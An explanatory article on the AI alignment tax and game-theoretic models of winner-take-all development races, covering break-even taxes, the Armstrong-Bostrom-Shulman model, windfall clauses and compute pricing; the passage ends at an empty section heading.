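# How small an alignment tax must be to survive a winner-take-all race

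## The alignment tax and the largest one a racing developer would pay

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It takes researchers, time and computing power (compute), and some alignment methods make the finished system slightly worse at other tasks. The alignment tax, which some authors call a safety tax, is what a developer gives up, in money or otherwise, to build a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one.

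A developer without rivals could accept a large alignment tax and finish later. AI developers have rivals, and some people expect the first to build a sufficiently advanced system to take the whole prize, whether that is a market or lasting military dominance. If they are right, a developer that slows down for safety risks losing the prize to one that does not. Researchers have been building formal models of such races since 2013, and these models can be used to study how large a tax a developer will accept. A developer's break-even tax is the largest alignment tax it would still accept, given what it expects its rivals to do. For some developers this is zero, so they would reject any safety measure that carried a tax. For others it depends on how far ahead they are, how dangerous they think haste is, and how much a short delay changes their odds of winning.

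### What a developer pays

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained the idea of an alignment tax in a 2019 talk, which he shared in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and credited the phrase to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" (quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry). The entry on the discussion forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is likely to fall somewhere in between.

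In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. The first is worse performance. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. Leike proposes measuring this tax by the extra compute the aligned model needs at run time to match the old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent.

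The second form is higher development cost, which includes researchers' effort, human feedback, and compute for the additional training. Leike roughly guessed that this cost for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, most of it independent of the model's size. The third form is delay. OpenAI needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an instruction-following model, and by the time of the post it could do the same job in about three.

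An alignment tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to an untuned model of similar size, because untuned models are not trained to be helpful. Developers don't need persuading to do this kind of alignment work. The difficulty is with measures that make a system safer but neither attract customers nor help the developer win the race.

The type of contest determines which of the three forms of the tax matters most. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. If a single project's AI system could improve itself very fast and give its owner control of the future, the contest would be mostly about dates. A project that finished 100 days after its rival would lose, even if its system had double the capability and cost half as much. If AI agents instead took over the economy gradually,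 across decades, the date would hardly matter, but small differences in price and quality would have time to add up. A race to be first is like the first case, so months are the natural unit for its alignment tax.

The alignment tax can change during a race. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) models how much safety investment is enough to keep a technology safe at each level of capability. A 10 percent tax means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability. Some problems have solutions that require almost no spending once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, like computer security, require continued spending because each advance creates new ways to attack. For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If that is right, the tax is highest when a developer is close to winning, and its willingness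 to accept small taxes earlier is weak evidence of what it would do then.

Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax, paying it and reducing it. Developers have to be willing to pay, and the EA Forum, another discussion site, lists two ways to make them willing, which are persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate. In a comment under Christiano's post, the researcher Rohin Shah describes one branch of AI policy work as improving the ability to pay. Reducing the tax is technical work, in which researchers can speed up the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or make the existing kinds easier to align.

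*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tries to reduce the tax by adding synthetic data to the pretraining mix. The method needs no new algorithm or architecture and appears to affect general capability only marginally. The paper defines the safety tax as both lost capability and the difficulty of implementing a technique, and predicts that developers will adopt techniques that score low on both. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests concentrating safety effort in a few places. If one action in a thousand could cause a catastrophe, a developer could use 100 times the normal compute on those actions alone, and its total compute would rise by only about 10 percent. This works only if somebody can identify those actions in advance, or can design the work so that the dangerous part stays small and guarded.

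Leike thought that a 10 percent tax might already be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who rent a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. In the same post, he accepts a tax of ten or even a hundred times for AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems do not compete for customers. If that research would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to only 11 percent. Whether a developer can accept a tax therefore depends as much on the terms of the competition as on the size of the tax.

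### The prize and what settles the race

A race is winner-take-all when the first to finish gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. People who expect such a race in AI usually argue that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Whether anyone could gain one is disputed, but a developer may believe it is possible, and that belief is what matters for the tax.

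Some authors infer almost directly from that belief that a racing developer would accept almost no alignment tax. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies that each want high AI capability for themselves and low capability for their opponent. Alignment slows the growth of capability. The paper concludes that in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, both push alignment down to a "minimum viable floor". But the players' objective has no term for disaster. Alignment reduces their capability and brings them nothing they value, so they would cut it even if they cared nothing about the opponent, whose capability they cannot change anyway. The result therefore doesn't depend on rivalry. The paper justifies leaving out disaster on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a prospective one. However, a developer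 that expects a careless victory to ruin the winner has a reason to accept slower capability growth in exchange for alignment.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a related claim about developers' actual behaviour. It describes the alignment tax as a burden of compute and time, and argues that developers in the United States and China are rationally choosing to minimise it. In support, it cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories. The closures are evidence of cuts, but they don't establish how much of the tax these laboratories still bear or where they would stop cutting.

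Both arguments omit an important distinction between how a race divides its prize and its decisiveness, which is how strongly a small difference in progress determines who wins. A lottery is entirely winner-take-all, but someone with 10 percent more tickets than you has only a slightly better chance of winning. A sprint is close to the other extreme, because a runner who is 1 percent faster than the field will usually win, whether the prize goes to one runner or to the first three.

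*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race that is winner-take-all but far from decisive. The winner receives 1 and each loser 0, provided no disaster occurs, but a developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the sum of everyone's. With two developers, one that performs 10 percent better than its rival wins about 52 percent of the time. In a fully decisive race, it would win every time, for the same prize. This formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls his contest arguably the most popular model of winner-take-all competition.

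When a race is measured in months, it is easier to use the gap between two developers than the ratio of their performance. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) traces contests based on the gap to the economist Jack Hirshleifer and gives the logit, an S-shaped curve, as the familiar example. If performance grows exponentially, a fixed number of months always corresponds to the same performance ratio, and Tullock's rule becomes the logit.

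### The break-even tax

The following calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the papers named above. Take two developers, one of which has a lead of Δ months (negative if it is behind). Its chance of winning is

P(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

σ, also measured in months, determines how much a given lead matters. A lead of one σ wins 73 percent of the time, a lead of two σ 88 percent, and a lead of five σ more than 99 percent. A lead of a few days can therefore decide the race if σ is small, while even a long lead leaves much to chance if σ is large.

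Let the prize be worth 1. A developer that skips safety keeps its whole lead, but if it wins, disaster follows with probability q. Losing and disaster are both worth 0. (A disaster worse than losing would change the sums.) Skipping is therefore worth (1 − q)P(Δ). A developer that pays the tax τ removes the danger and gives up τ months, so paying is worth P(Δ − τ). It pays if

P(Δ − τ) ≥ (1 − q)P(Δ)

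The break-even tax τ* is the value at which the two sides are equal. Writing out the left side and turning both sides upside down gives e^(−(Δ − τ*)/σ) = 1/((1 − q)P(Δ)) − 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

τ* = Δ + σ ln( 1/((1 − q)P(Δ)) − 1 )

If two rivals are level and skipping safety carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, a developer that skips it wins half the time and keeps the prize in nine of ten wins, for an expected 0.45 of the prize. Safety is therefore worth adopting until it lowers the developer's chance of winning to 45 percent, which gives a break-even tax of 0.20σ. The table gives the break-even tax for other leads and beliefs about the danger.

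| Lead before the tax | Chance of winning | τ* if q = 1% | τ* if q = 10% | τ* if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ behind | 12% | 0.01σ | 0.12σ | 0.76σ |
| Level | 50% | 0.02σ | 0.20σ | 1.10σ |
| 2σ ahead | 88% | 0.08σ | 0.66σ | 2.24σ |
| 5σ ahead | 99.3% | 0.92σ | 2.87σ | 5.01σ |

At q = 10 percent, a developer 2σ ahead would give up about a third of its lead for alignment, and one 5σ ahead would give up well over half, because a developer that far ahead is already close to certain to win and losing the first months barely changes that. However far behind a developer falls, its break-even tax at the same q never drops below about 0.11σ, because even a developer with a tiny chance of winning prefers a slightly smaller chance of winning something it could keep.

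Which column applies to a developer depends on its own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. When rivals are level, a developer that puts the danger at 1 percent will accept a tax a tenth as large as a developer that puts it at 10 percent would. The formula also covers safety work that lowers the danger without eliminating it. If the work leaves a probability r of disaster, 1 − q becomes (1 − q)/(1 − r). Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent therefore justifies about the same tax as eliminating a risk of 11 percent.

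For a developer three months ahead with q at 10 percent, the largest acceptable tax falls and then rises as the race becomes more decisive. It is 2.3 months when σ is ten months, about 0.95 when σ is two months, 1.2 when σ is one month, and 2.45 when σ is a quarter of a month. A month's delay reduces the leader's chance of winning only slightly in a very noisy race, and more in a moderately decisive one. In a very decisive race, any lead at all is enough to win, so the leader can give up nearly all of its lead. As σ goes to zero, the break-even tax approaches the full three months, regardless of the size of q, as long as q is above zero.

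Level rivals have no such reserve. Their break-even tax at the same four values of σ is 2.0, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 months, and it approaches zero as σ does. In that limit, a developer that accepts any tax while its equal accepts none is certain to lose. People who say that competition eliminates every safety measure that slows development have this case in mind, and here they are right or nearly right. But for any σ above zero and any real danger, some positive tax survives even when the winner takes all.

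The table takes the rival's position as given, but the rival is making the same choice. Suppose two evenly matched developers face the same tax. If one pays, the other can skip and pull ahead by τ, which raises its chance of winning from one half to P(τ) but leaves it with the danger. At q = 10 percent, skipping isn't worthwhile as long as the tax is below 0.22σ. If the other developer skips instead, the limit is the 0.20σ from the table. Both developers therefore pay any tax below 0.20σ, whatever each expects of the other, and both skip any tax above 0.22σ. Between the two figures there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both pay and one in which neither does, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to pay.

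That gap is too narrow to matter much at q = 10 percent, but it widens quickly as q rises. Once q reaches 50 percent, two evenly matched developers can sustain any tax, even in a fully decisive race, provided each expects the other to accept it. This is because skipping the tax at most doubles a developer's 50 percent chance of winning and destroys at least half the value of winning. In this model, developers therefore abandon every tax only when evenly matched rivals are in a fully decisive race and either put q below 50 percent or expect each other to skip.

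### From compute to months

The alignment tax often takes the form of lost compute, so using the formula requires converting that loss into months of delay. If a developer's compute doubles every D months and it gives up a fraction f of it, the remaining share takes D × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months to grow to the size of the original full supply. With a doubling time of six months, giving up 10 percent causes a delay of about 0.9 months, and giving up half causes a delay of six months.

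Six months is a reasonable round number for how long a leading laboratory's computing power takes to double. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, which is a doubling every six months. The group's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), shows the compute used to train frontier language models doubling every 5.2 months since 2020. At that rate, losing 10 percent of its compute would set a developer back 0.8 months. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles more slowly, every nine months, and the same loss would set back a developer whose supply grew only at that rate by 1.4 months.

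The conversion is crude because it compares the compute two developers have on a given day and ignores the research they have already accumulated. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) accounts for that research. In its baseline scenario, a laboratory takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Halving the share of compute used for research cuts the pace to about 71 percent and delays the finish by 4.1 months, compared with six months under the simple conversion. The delay grows from zero and would approach six months if the race went on long enough. Without any growth in compute, the same cut would delay the finish by 7.5 months.

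The same holds for smaller cuts. Gan starts the laboratory with half its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and the rest serving customers. If the laboratory doubles the safety share by taking compute from capability research, that research loses a tenth of its compute, which by Gan's equation delays the finish by about 0.6 months. If it takes the compute from serving customers instead, capabilities arrive on their original dates. The tax still falls on the services customers receive, but it doesn't slow the laboratory in the race unless the lost business later reduces its supply of chips.

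Suppose a developer sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and must give up a tenth of its research compute to avoid it. By the simple rule, it needs a break-even tax of 0.9 months, which a developer level with its rival has only if σ is at least four and a half months. By Gan's figure, a σ of three months is enough. If σ is only one month, the developer will accept the tax only if it already has a lead of about two and a half months by the simple rule, or a little under two by Gan's figure.

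## The first formal model: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The break-even calculation above treated safety as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each developer choose its own level of safety. The paper was a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, and several later race models extend it.

### The rules of the race

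In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, so the race is winner-take-all.

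Each team draws its capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The score is capability minus safety, so each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability, and s is also the team's alignment tax. Full safety always lowers the score by 1, and µ measures how much the teams differ in capability compared with that reduction. If µ is 2, the reduction is half the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If µ is 0.1, it is ten times the gap, and the weakest team can beat the strongest by choosing less safety.

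The model is unchanged if these units are months. Suppose the strongest possible team is M months ahead of the weakest and full safety takes T months. Then µ is M/T, and a team that chooses safety s has an alignment tax of sT months.

The authors look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

### When nobody knows any team's capability

In this case a team doesn't even know its own capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman defend this assumption as close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

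Since the teams can't tell themselves apart, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win (1 − e)s, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, se. Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss balance:

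se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team takes full safety precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Otherwise the risk is 1 − µ/(en).

So two teams at full enmity keep full safety whenever it sets them back by no more than half the range of capability. This is a winner-take-all race that the smallest lead decides, and the teams have equal chances. In the earlier calculation, rivals who knew they were level could end up with almost no safety in such a race. These teams don't know how their capabilities compare, and a small cut in safety changes the outcome only if those capabilities happen to be very close. Their ignorance therefore has the same effect as luck had in the earlier calculation.

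Each team accepts a tax of M/(en) months, up to a maximum of T, the time full safety takes. Two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) in a field where capability varies by up to twelve months (M = 12) will each give up as much as six months. If full safety takes six months or less, they achieve it. If it takes twelve, they still spend six and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Reducing the time full safety takes from twelve months wouldn't change how long they spend on it until it took less than six, but they would get more safety from the same six months.

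### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can choose its safety level based on x, so the equilibrium is now a rule s(x) that every team follows. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that a more capable team still gets a higher score under this rule. A team with capability x then wins if all n − 1 others are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

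If such a team cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals slightly more capable than itself. How many it overtakes depends on the slope of the rule, s′(x). More capable teams also take more precautions, which pulls the scores closer together than the capabilities, so the cut carries the team past rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives

s(x) · e(n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′(x))µ^(n−1)) = (x/µ)^(n−1)

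Most of this cancels, leaving e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)). A straight line through zero solves it:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

The rule applies up to x = en − e + 1, and any team more capable than that chooses full safety. For two teams at full enmity the divisor is 2, so each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A strong team can be careful because it is likely to win anyway, while a weak one has little chance unless it takes risks.

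The winner is always the most capable team, so the risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s(x) over the likely capabilities of the winner:

risk = 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1

risk = (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise

In the upper formula n multiplies µ, and in the lower one it is an exponent.

### When every team knows every capability

With everything public, only the two most capable teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

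(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without provoking a challenge, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. At full enmity this is Δ, so the leader uses exactly its whole lead for safety. The earlier break-even formula gave the same result for a fully decisive race.

Below full enmity, the leader can choose a safety level greater than its lead and still win. With e at one half and a lead of 0.3, it chooses safety of 0.6. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3. It gets 0.3 by losing, so it has no reason to try.

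This isn't the only equilibrium when e is below 1. If the runner-up took no precautions, the leader would have to limit its safety to Δ to win, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice. But the runner-up would be choosing a safety level at which it would rather lose than win. Ruling out such choices leaves the paper's answer, Δ/e.

The gap between the top two teams is usually small when there are many teams, and averaging over all possible gaps gives the overall risk:

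risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e

risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) otherwise

### Why information raises the risk

With two teams at full enmity and µ = 2, both take full safety if neither knows either team's capability, and the risk is 0. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3 and it gives up half of that for safety, so the average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader is at least one unit ahead a quarter of the time and takes full safety. The rest of the time it is closer to its rival and has to cut safety, and the overall risk is 5/12.

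These are the risks for the same two teams at other values of µ, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| µ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

As µ approaches zero, the teams hardly differ in capability, so the most reckless one wins and safety disappears in every column. At full enmity, no alignment tax survives in those conditions, regardless of what the teams know.

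At the other end of the table, what the teams know makes a large difference. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ grows. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the probability of a close runner-up falls only in proportion to 1/µ. A very capable leader will cut safety if it knows a rival is close behind, but would be careful if it didn't know.

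Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. But the risk can be higher when teams know less. For two teams with e and µ both at one half, it is 67 percent if everything is public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability. When everything is public, low enmity lets a leader choose a safety level several times its lead. A team that knows only its own capability x never chooses a safety level above x, however low the enmity, so even the winner's safety level is low when µ is small.

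The finding also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck and found that public information was riskier than private information only in highly decisive races.

### More teams and less enmity

A third or fourth competitor usually makes the race more dangerous. With µ = 2 and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent when nobody knows anything, and to about 67 percent in both of the other cases. The risk rises in the first case because a small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has, but does harm only if the team wins, which is unlikely when it has many rivals.

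The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and µ is high. At an enmity of one half and µ = 2, the risk is 44 percent with five teams and 19 percent with two. At µ = 5, it falls to 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two. With more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman don't recommend splitting up teams, because this would help only in very specific situations and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

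Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. For two teams with µ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33 percent to 19 percent if they know only their own capability, and from 42 percent to 23 percent if everything is public. Enmity is also something people can plausibly change. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. It treats µ as mostly a matter of technology, although funders could favour approaches to AI in which skimping on safety gains little.

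Secrecy is harder to recommend, even where it reduces risk in the model. Teams that hide their progress may struggle to trust each other, and without trust they can't easily agree to be more careful than they would be in equilibrium.

### Sharing the prize

Enmity can also fall because losing becomes less bad. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the 2013 model, mainly for the case where all capabilities are public during the race.

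The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. How much the firms value the donated money depends on a second kind of enmity, e_d, which is 0 if a donation is as good as winning the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Winner and losers value the donations equally, so the donated part of the prize gives nobody a reason to race. Firms compete only for the rest, and they behave as if their enmity were

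e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_d)

The leader's safety is still its lead divided by enmity, but enmity is now smaller. For two firms with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, expected safety without a pledge is 77 percent. If e_d is 0.4, a pledge of half the prize raises it to 85 percent, and a pledge of 90 percent raises it to 96 percent. A pledge of the whole prize raises it to 100 percent, because a firm that keeps nothing by winning has no reason to take a risk to win.

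Firms might not sign. In the same example, a firm expects a payoff of 0.578 with no clause, 0.575 if everyone pledges half, and 0.60 if everyone pledges everything. Under the half pledge, firms give up slightly more than the extra safety is worth to them. Bova and colleagues find that the strongest clauses are often the easiest to justify, and that firms have more to gain as the race becomes more dangerous. To stop each firm waiting for the others, they suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has signed.

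A leader can also gain from a pledge made after the capabilities are known. Suppose it is 0.25 ahead, so it would choose a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.5. If all the firms then pledge 62.5 percent of the prize, the leader can choose full safety without provoking its rival, and its payoff rises to 0.75, even though its alignment tax is four times its lead. The paper therefore argues that a leader wouldn't want to scrap an earlier agreement, though it might want to renegotiate a very strong one.

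A firm that wins a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore the courts and break the agreement. The clause reduces the pressure to race only if rivals believe the winner will pay.

A 2023 post on the EA Forum, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, disputes the assumption that winner and losers value the donations equally. If the winning firm's managers choose the causes, they gain control of a vast political and philanthropic budget, and rivals with different politics have even more reason to stop them. In the model, the donated part of the prize then no longer cancels out. If the winner values directing the money as much as keeping it, and rivals would rather the winner kept it, the pledge increases the effective enmity.

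The post suggests fixing the beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones for every firm. One commenter replied that the original proposal would give the money to a trust outside the developer's control. The author answered that, as far as they knew, no firm had set up a legally binding trust of that kind, and that managers would have great influence over the design of any such trust.

AI companies have since pledged much less than the firms in the example. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, report that Anthropic plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve. The company says this would bring the share dedicated to the public good to roughly 20 percent. If both firms in the example pledged 5 percent of the prize, expected safety would rise by less than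 one percentage point. If they pledged 20 percent, it would rise by about three points, to 80 percent. These estimates overstate the effect of Anthropic's pledge, which binds no competitor. Anthropic has also said little about who will benefit, so its rivals can't yet know whether they would prefer the donations to the profits.

### What the model leaves out

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version, adds the condition "should these results persist in more realistic models" to its abstract. Several of the model's simplifications directly affect the tax.

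In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and then the race ends. Real developers can watch each other and change course. A team that had cut corners for years might slow down if it came to believe that its next system could be catastrophic, and a rival might follow or try to overtake it. The paper suggests that teams could reach the equilibrium by each reducing safety a little in response to the others, but it doesn't model those steps. It therefore doesn't show whether teams would stop at a safer point if they could see where the process was heading.

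In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When all information is public and enmity is at its maximum, the runner-up drops all its precautions, but this adds no risk because its AI is never used. In reality, a careless loser might still finish and deploy its system, or have an accident while developing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, and found that the more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side can leave some of the safety work to the other.

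The model also caps enmity, e, at 1, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. At that limit a disaster is no worse than losing, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to avoid one. Most people would consider a catastrophe that kills them worse than losing, so their e is below 1. If a disaster is as much worse than losing as losing is worse than winning, e is one half, and if the disaster is worse than that, e is lower. At one half, a leader whose position is public can already accept a tax of twice its lead.

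## Splitting one compute budget between safety and speed

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety cancels a unit of capability, and the teams pay nothing for either. A real developer has to pay for both, and both largely use the same chips. Jensen and colleagues, whose contest rule appeared earlier, include this spending in their model and let the cost of safety grow or shrink as systems improve.

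### Two uses for the same compute

Each developer buys compute at a fixed price and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends x on performance and y on safety, it gets

p = B · x^β

s = A · y^α / p^θ

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer's system causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how well each kind scales with compute. At β = 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the compute.

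The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, a developer that doubles its performance without spending more on safety halves its odds of avoiding disaster. If those odds were 9 to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety. θ is negative if higher-performing systems are easier to make safe, or if only safe systems count as performing well. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. They call a high θ a large safety tax because a given level of safety then requires more spending.

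As before, a developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, and only the winner gets the prize of 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss of d. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, while in a second version only the winner can.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c. Its performance rises by a factor of c^β, so its odds of safety change by a factor of

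c^α / c^(θβ) = c^(α − θβ)

This is above 1 only if θ is below α/β. With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a developer that starts with a 10 percent risk doubles its compute, the risk falls to 8.5 percent when θ is 0.5 but rises to 11.7 percent when θ is 1.5.

The safety budget has to grow faster when θ is higher. At θ = 1, a developer that wants to double its performance at the same level of risk needs four times as much compute for both performance and safety, so safety's share stays the same. At θ = 2, it needs four times as much for performance and sixteen times as much for safety. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise until systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, which means θ would be above the threshold α/β until then. If that is right, cheaper compute will make the race more dangerous over that period.

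Developers can change their split when the price of compute changes, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium numerically, adjusting each developer's spending to the others' until nobody gained by changing. For identical developers, safety still rose with the price of compute only when θ was above α/β. They tested this at many parameter values but didn't prove it. They don't estimate θ, and they point out that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

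### What a developer would give up

Jensen and colleagues don't calculate a break-even tax, but it follows from their payoffs. If two evenly matched rivals each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster is no worse than losing (d = 0), each would give up as much as 18 percent of its performance to remove its own risk. At β = 0.5, that is a third of the compute it spends on performance. This is the same result as the 0.20σ in the earlier calculation, expressed in compute. With five evenly matched rivals, the most each would give up falls to 12 percent of performance.

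Most decisions about safety are smaller than this. If a developer gives up 1 percent of its performance, its chance of winning falls by q(1 − q) percentage points. Avoiding a disaster is worth q + d to it. It therefore breaks even if its chance of avoiding a disaster rises by

q(1 − q)/(q + d) percent

A low figure means that the developer will pay for even a small improvement in safety:

| Chance of winning | Safety gain needed if d = 0 | Safety gain needed if d = 1 |
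|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90% | 0.08% |
| 40% | 0.60% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.17% |
| 60% | 0.40% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

If d is zero, a lead makes the leader more willing to accept the alignment tax and the laggard less willing by the same amount. If d is 1, a large lead makes both more willing, because the outcome is almost settled and neither can change it much by cutting back on safety. A small lead changes very little.

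This is why narrowing the gap between rivals can reduce safety. At d = 1, if a developer with a 90 percent chance of winning loses its lead, it needs a safety gain more than three times as large to justify the same sacrifice, and its rival needs one twice as large as before.

### Using subsidies to create a lead

A government or cloud provider could give one developer a lead by selling it cheaper compute. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's compute price fixed and lowered the other's. Unless θ was low, safety fell at first, because the favoured developer's performance outpaced its safety. But as that developer's compute price approached zero, the chance of a safe outcome rose towards 1. Its rival could hardly compete, so the favoured developer gained almost nothing from more performance and could spend its compute on safety.

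This result requires d to be above zero. The table suggests why: at d = 0, a developer with almost no chance of winning still has little reason to be careful. The result also requires a fixed prize, because a developer that wants better AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, would have other uses for the compute.

Few governments could make compute nearly free for one company, so modest subsidies matter more. In one set of simulations, one developer was twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and a subsidy halved the price of compute. When θ was moderately high, subsidising only the more productive developer was safest. When θ was very high, subsidising neither was safest. When θ was low and any developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive developer was safer than subsidising the more productive one, because a wider gap would have led the less productive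 developer to take more risks.

Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire. When one developer was more careful because it had more to lose from a disaster (a higher d), it was often safer in the simulations to subsidise its rival. A careless developer has less reason to cut corners once it is ahead, and a careful one won't cut many to catch up. But if only the winner can cause a disaster, and the developers disagree enough about how hard safety is to achieve, it is safer to help the one that thinks safety is harder.

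*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, concludes that price changes alone aren't an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests offsetting part of the tax with discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. If a developer receives 10 percent more compute for passing and spends a tenth of its new total on safety, it still has 99 percent of its original compute for performance.

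### More firms and the decision to keep racing

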